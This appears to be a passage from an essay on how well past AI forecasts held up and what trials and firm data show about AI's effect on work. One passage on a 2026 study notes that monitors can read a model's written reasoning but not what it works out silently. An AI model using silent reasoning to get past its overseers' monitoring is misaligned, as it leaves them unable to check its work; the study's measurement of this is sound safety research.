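A year later, the organisers made the test harder by using a program to select source texts that would probably be difficult for machines, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For translations from Czech, the human translators also got speech transcripts corrected against the video, while the systems got the uncorrected automatic transcripts. Even with these advantages, human translations were in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs. The best systems still had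 trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender, and Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, warned in an interview with the trade publication Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable.

Even the disappointing machine translations of the 1960s were good enough for some purposes. Hutchins notes that they satisfied many recipients who wanted information quickly. The committee calculated that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output if more than 20 people were going to read the document, so the machine was already the cheaper option for a paper that one specialist wanted to skim. Machines in 1966 clearly could not translate as well as people, but knowing that was of limited use to the specialist.

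### Dreyfus, Papert and chess

In a 1965 paper, Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic who was arguing with his colleagues at MIT about AI, reported that chess programs could not yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. This became a famous case of a sceptic being proved wrong, and people have often retold it as the refutation of a claim that no computer could ever play chess. But Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess described the programs that existed in 1965, so his loss to a 1967 program did not refute it.

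Papert did at least separate the claims before attacking them. He found three in Dreyfus's work:

- There is some limit to what computers can achieve in principle.
- AI research has stagnated after its early successes.
- The limit for tasks such as chess and translation is not far beyond what programs have already done.

Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, and his essay, an unpublished draft, called Dreyfus incompetent. The division is still useful because some of the claims held up better than others.

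Papert dismissed the first claim, pointing out that people have limits too and that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless somebody says where it is. MacHack's victory isn't evidence for or against that claim.

In response to Dreyfus's claim that AI was stagnating, Papert asked how he was measuring progress and found that he mostly cited early work that had appeared in anthologies. Dreyfus treated a 1960 game, in which a child beat a program that still had bugs, as if it were recent. MacHack's win is relevant here because it shows that chess programs had improved while Dreyfus was relying on old results. But Papert's confidence that there was no stagnation looks less justified when applied to general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to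 see how hard human-level AI was likely to be. According to one history he quotes, the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of that decade than it had ten years before.

The third claim proved wrong about chess when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Dreyfus thought that good chess, too, depends on seeing at once what matters. That may well be true of people, but Deep Blue, which had some chess knowledge built in, won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. Papert had warned in 1968 that our impression of how our own minds work doesn't tell us how a machine has to work to get the same result. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times larger might do.

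The optimists were also wrong about chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. When Simon's deadline ran out in 1967, computers could beat Dreyfus, a philosophy professor, but were nowhere near beating the champion. Someone comparing the two men's predictions then might have judged Dreyfus the winner. Thirty years later, the same person would have concluded that Simon was right that a computer would become champion, though badly wrong about when.

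### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy held a press conference about the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. There, an IBM computer learned after about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to see, speak, write and walk, to make copies of itself, and to become conscious.

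This is about as pure a case of the first-step fallacy as one could find, and here we know what the next obstacle was. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold, θ. Suppose there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the machine has to answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ then have to satisfy four conditions:

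- w₁ > θ (yes when only the first input is 1)
- w₂ > θ (yes when only the second is 1)
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (no when both are 1)
- 0 ≤ θ (no when both are 0)

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the sum of the weights must be greater than θ. This contradicts the third condition, so no weights meet all the conditions, and training can't find any.

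Marvin Minsky and Papert proved more general results about the limits of simple perceptrons in a 1969 book. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, money for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. This was an overreaction in the other direction, because the proofs applied to simple networks, and adding a layer of units between input and output solves the two-input problem. Papert's role is a little awkward, since a year earlier he had accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that the problem was unsolvable. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but they suspected that extending the work to them would be fruitless.

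Neural networks now see, talk and write, but this does not vindicate the Navy's forecast. The forecast, which also included consciousness, had no deadline, so it could never be proved wrong. The later successes needed deeper networks, a practical way to train them and vastly more computing, and nobody could have inferred any of these from a machine sorting marked cards. But the episode is also bad evidence that neural networks were a dead end, as many people believed for years afterwards.

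### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He had good evidence that programs were rapidly getting better at recognising images.

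Hospitals are still training radiologists in 2026, as Hinton's longer deadline arrives. In 2025, American programmes offered about 1,200 radiology training places, a record, and the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

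He predicted that software would read scans better than people, and that radiologists would then be unnecessary. The first prediction has come true only for some findings on some kinds of scan. The second was plainly wrong for the period he gave. Even a perfect forecast of scores on image tests would not have supported it, because radiologists do more than read images.

People have both overestimated and underestimated driverless cars. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile route in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. In the same year the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Only nineteen months after the desert trial, five vehicles finished a 132-mile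 desert course, which showed that the 2004 result was a poor measure of what was possible.

People who extrapolated from such successes did no better. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began offering driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Brin was about three years too early if one suburban area counts, and much further off if "ordinary people" means people in most cities. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. Cruise, one of Waymo's main rivals, stopped its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later gave up on robotaxis.

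By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Those rides are evidence against any verdict from 2018 or 2023 that the technology had failed. But they came more than twenty years after the 2004 desert race, and most people still can't order a driverless car. The desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so the improvement between 2004 and 2005 was little help in predicting how long it would take to handle them.

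### Early dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check, partly because the famous ones are often misquoted. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals. In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is easy to believe because the article contains many errors, including the name "Ronald Turing".

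Other forecasts are authentic but were wrong. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to start designing better machines in 1978, setting off an explosion of progress. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. The targets differ slightly, but the 1970 forecast was for 24 years ahead, compared with 20 in 1959.

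Good's forecast may not have been typical. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. 27% said within 20 years (by 1992), 32% said between 20 and 50 years (by 2022), and 42% said more than 50. The last and largest group was right, unless one counts the chatbots of 2022 as having adult human intelligence. The answers also contradict the common story that early experts all expected it soon. The respondents don't seem to have been asked how confident they were, so we can't say how surprised each group should have been.

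By the late 1970s some pioneers had learned to make forecasts that were hard to prove wrong. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", a forecast that can't be shown to be too early until 2477.

Surveys about the future of AI have improved, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, found that the field lacks forecasts old enough to test how well calibrated forecasters are. In a large survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before. The estimate for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so it isn't clear how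 much any single date means. Forecasts of several kinds have moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues consider a stronger signal than any one of them. But this shift doesn't yet show that the newer forecasts are better, especially when the forecasters have all been watching the same models.

### Forecasts with a score

More recent forecasts often have a deadline and a number, so they are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with questions about AI. Forecasters estimated when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The AI experts gave this about an 8.6% chance by 2025, and the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from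 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

One way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The experts score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters, who gave a probability of 2.3%, score 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups did poorly, but an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so a single question can't show whether a forecaster judged badly or was unlucky. Several questions about AI give better evidence, but their errors can share a cause. If reasoning models improve faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, coding and science will all be too low, and counting them as separate mistakes exaggerates the evidence.

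Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, on quantitative measures, progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the forecast pace. For example, it had expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best scores that summer were about 75%. The group deserves credit for reporting the miss, since it had a motive to grade itself leniently.

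Progress at two-thirds of the forecast speed makes little difference over a few months. But if that pace continued, an event forecast for two years away would take three years, and one forecast for ten years away would take fifteen.

*Think Fast*, a 2026 study of what models can do without writing out any reasoning, made a forecast that appears to have been too low. This ability matters for safety because people who monitor a model can read what it writes but not what it works out silently. The study measures a time horizon, as METR does, but makes the model answer at once. It put GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes and forecast that the figure would pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra was already 15 to 40 minutes.

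The forecast looks far too slow, though by how much is uncertain. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the suite, like METR's, had too few hard tasks. A direct fit to the tasks with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the range of uncertainty. The researchers who ran the tests therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate would be higher if Astra could do some of those tasks. Dropping all the tasks it had mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the model's best results.

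All these estimates are above 7 minutes, but they combine very different skills. When the researchers fitted each set of tasks separately and excluded those that gave no usable estimate, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds, on a number puzzle, to over two and a half hours, with a median of only 2 or 3 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizons ranged from under a minute to about an hour. The improvement is more certain, because Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets. On ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Astra scored 55% without written reasoning, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5.

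### Which way the errors went

| Forecast | How far ahead | Progress was |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion | 10 years | Slower, by 30 years |
| Good, 1962: machines that set off an explosion of progress | 16 years | Slower, by at least 48 years |
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people in self-driving cars | 5 years | Slower, by 3 years or more |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | 5 to 10 years | Slower |
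| Tournament experts, 2022: a gold medal in mathematics | 3 years | Faster than most expected |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: its measurable predictions for that year | Under 1 year | Slower, at about two-thirds of the pace |
| *Think Fast*, 2026: 7 minutes without written reasoning | Under 2 years | Faster, on a rough estimate |

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecasts would also belong in the "faster" group, because two months later she thought they were much too conservative. So would the curve on which time horizons levelled off at about three hours.

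The long-range forecasts in the table were too optimistic and the short-range ones too pessimistic, but this may not be a general rule, because the long-range forecasts are also older and concern different things. Simon predicted that a computer would be the best chess player in the world, and Good predicted a machine cleverer than any person, while the recent forecasts are mostly about tests. Long-range forecasts from the last few years could show whether the length matters, but their dates haven't arrived yet.

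The kind of outcome being forecast may matter more. Brin and Hinton looked only a few years ahead, and both expected a change in how people travel or work too soon. Such changes require permission, trust, equipment and ways to handle rare cases, which test scores don't measure. Forecasters of test scores have lately been too pessimistic. But *AI 2027* was partly about test scores and was too optimistic, so this is at best a tendency in a handful of cases.

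### Why these cases give no success rate

Counting these examples can't show whether trends beat shortfalls, or the reverse, because people mostly retell the striking cases, as they do with the histories of other technologies. If a researcher correctly predicted in 1970 that her program would be slightly better the next year, nobody has collected that forecast. The fuller collections have a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one published set came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one man had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from friends who read each other's work are not independent tests.

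The cases also don't divide neatly between the two methods. ALPAC compared machines with people, but it also compared machine translation in 1964 with machine translation in 1954. Dreyfus pointed to what programs couldn't do and to what he saw as stagnation, and he also had a theory of why they would fail. That theory was most clearly at fault when he turned out to be wrong about chess, so it would be odd to blame the error on measuring how far machines fall short of people.

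Many verdicts on AI can also be made right or wrong by choosing when to judge them, unless the person who gave them named a date. Sceptics of machine translation had the stronger case in 1976 but had lost that advantage by 2024. People who were optimistic about neural networks in 1958 looked foolish in 1970, but by 2026 they looked merely early.

Hindsight makes the right answer look easier to find than it was. Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed about AI in the 1960s. He guessed that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, but he couldn't say whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions.

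A fair comparison would start with a list of tests chosen without knowing the results. For each test, one forecaster would see only the latest scores and the human baseline, and another would see only the earlier scores. Both would estimate the probability of reaching a given level by a given date, and a third person would score all the forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar, with forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and regular checks of influential models against what happened. Such a tournament could provide some evidence about one-year forecasts fairly quickly, but the first results for ten-year forecasts made now would arrive in 2036.

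## Evidence from AI at work

Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about radiologists partly because reading scans is only part of their job. Any test can leave out much of the work it is supposed to represent, so researchers also study what happens when people use AI in their jobs, or when AI does a whole job alone.

Researchers have four main ways to study AI at work. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it for, so that AI is the only systematic difference between the groups. Researchers can also observe a firm and compare what employees produce before and after they start using AI, though the keenest or busiest employees may start first. Experts can compare finished work by people and by AI. Finally, AI developers and other organisations can analyse their own records, which are detailed but hard for outsiders to check.

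### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants were programmers working on open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code.

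Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI for it. AI can inflate other measures of output, because a programmer may write longer code that does the same thing or split one change into three. Fixing the list of jobs in advance limits this problem. The researchers then calculated

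change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 jobs, using AI increased the time programmers needed by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts were further off, with those in economics predicting a reduction of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

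The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

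- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The trial was too small to establish how much each of these mattered. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

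In preliminary tests, AI agents also worked alone on some of the same projects. They could often write code that did the main part of a job, but they typically left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code would pass a benchmark that checks only whether it works, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

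METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Neither result rules out a small slowdown, and the returning programmers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some jobs off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided listing jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

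A hypothetical programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a 40% saving. If the programmer's list omits three of the jobs that AI speeds up, the researchers measure a fall from 70 hours to 54, a saving of only 23%. As AI gets more useful, people have more reason to leave such jobs out, so a trial of this kind could miss a growing part of the improvement.

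METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a job had taken. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

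### A trial that was out of date when it appeared

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through a series of tasks, without a teacher or written instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

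Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

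Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

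AI helped beginners much more in biology tests on a computer than at a laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who had seen only that result could easily have overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues' trial began on 26 June 2025 with the models of that time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to the participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial could therefore be sound and still not show how much help a beginner could get from the models available in February, which many readers wanted to know.

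The people in a trial can become unrepresentative too. These participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Beginners with more practice might benefit more from the same models.

Some findings will probably last longer than others. Better models may stop producing wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already produces fewer. Learning to handle cells without contaminating them may depend more on watching somebody do it, so a more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't necessarily help. These are guesses, and the age of the result is a reason to repeat the trial. It would be a mistake to assume that newer models would pass it.

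### Estimates from records and surveys

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on seven of its own technical staff. It collected 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. A language model read a summary of each record and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent.

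The answers ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR treats these as rough upper limits on how much more productive AI made its staff, because they cover only the work for which people chose to use AI. In its example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. That eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive overall.

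Some of the extra work may also be worth little. In a small sample from one person, nearly half of the estimated time was for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI. If half of the researcher's coding were also work of this kind, and it was worthless, the gain for the whole day would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold.

A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers distinguished speed from value. A scientist might use AI to build an interactive display of her data much faster than she could alone, even if her project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR phrased the question.

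Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. The median respondent thought, in retrospect, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The trial was under way then, and AI was slowing its programmers down while they believed it was helping, although the survey covered different people and different work.

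### More code, but not much more software

Firms' records show what employees produced, regardless of whether they felt faster. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

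Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI didn't change. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI brought an immediate gain of about 12%, and most of the rest came as developers used it more. But the company hadn't assigned AI at random, and two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

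The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that employees weren't just submitting smaller ones to raise a count their boss might be watching. Developers also worked only about one more day a month. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, while the estimate for older projects was 12% and might have been due to chance. METR's 2025 trial used projects that were ten years old on average, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

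The extra output came with higher spending and less human review. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026, or about twelve times as much per pull request. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is reassuring, but that measure wouldn't reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years.

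A merged pull request still isn't a product that anybody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone:

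| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues argue that this is because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and AI has sped up these stages much less. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low, meaning that more AI output does not easily make up for less human effort.

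A simplified version of their model, with a single stage, shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into software. If both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises A to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code couldn't raise it above 1.26. To raise output further, a company would need more human effort at the later stages, or AI that could also do those stages.

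Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since the middle of 2025, quickly in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is what the company in He and colleagues' study makes.

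### Finished work, judged by people

App downloads are a crude measure of quality. In two tests from the autumn of 2025, people judged the finished work directly. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals in the same field compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

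GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in roughly 40% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed fewer than 2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The scores are on different scales. A second expert exactly as good as the first would lose about half of the GDPval comparisons that weren't ties, so 40% is already close to human level. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are also longer on average, and many require several kinds of file that have to fit together. A model that writes a good report from complete instructions may still be unable to produce an animated film. Both scores date from the tests' launch and describe a model released in August 2025, so they are dated in the same way as the trials.

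Research is harder to judge because there may be no model answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may be hard to please when they have already answered the question themselves. But a test that checked only whether the agents' code ran might have counted both as successes.

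Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between doing work and getting results. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, yet it found no sustained doubling of the pace. These findings are compatible. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, then the whole job takes 74% of the original time and the pace rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Under these assumptions, Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace. In practice, Claude's part takes some time and people have to check it, though Claude may also speed up the work that people still lead.

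### Testing people and AI together

Most benchmarks test AI alone, although many of the people in these studies were working with it. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test people and AI as a team much more often. They think that treating a problem as solved once a machine beats people encourages developers to build replacements for workers. It also gives developers little reason to improve abilities that matter only when AI works with people, such as asking a useful question or making mistakes easy to spot. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar case in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* and called such tests "centaur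 evaluations".

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real programming jobs under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working side by side, and a person who hands the job to AI and returns later. Besides speed and quality, researchers would measure how often people rightly accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well they solve problems without AI before and after the experiment. METR's 2025 trial had only two conditions, with the same programmers allowed to use AI on some jobs but not on others. It could not show whether the programmers were gradually losing skills, or whether an agent left alone would have done better than a programmer working with AI.

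The strongest argument for such tests is that they measure what an employer with human staff wants to know. But they have the same problems as trials. People differ in how well they use AI, participants have to be paid, and the models may be out of date before the results appear. Kulveit and colleagues propose using simulated people for quick early checks and real people before a system goes into use, though they admit that simulations probably miss human tiredness, moods and biases.

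A team's score can also hide how the AI would perform alone. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of ten, and the person working with it catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. The team then lets a serious mistake through in one job out of a hundred. If the company later removes the person, that rate becomes ten times as high, which no one could have predicted from the team's score alone. A team test can miss improvements too, because a much better agent may barely raise the score if the person already limits what the team can do.

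Researchers would therefore have to record every mistake the person caught and also run the agent without help, including on jobs that people would normally keep for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep testing AI on its own for this sort of purpose. Their example is driverless cars, which need thorough testing on their own even though they share the road with human drivers and people monitor them.
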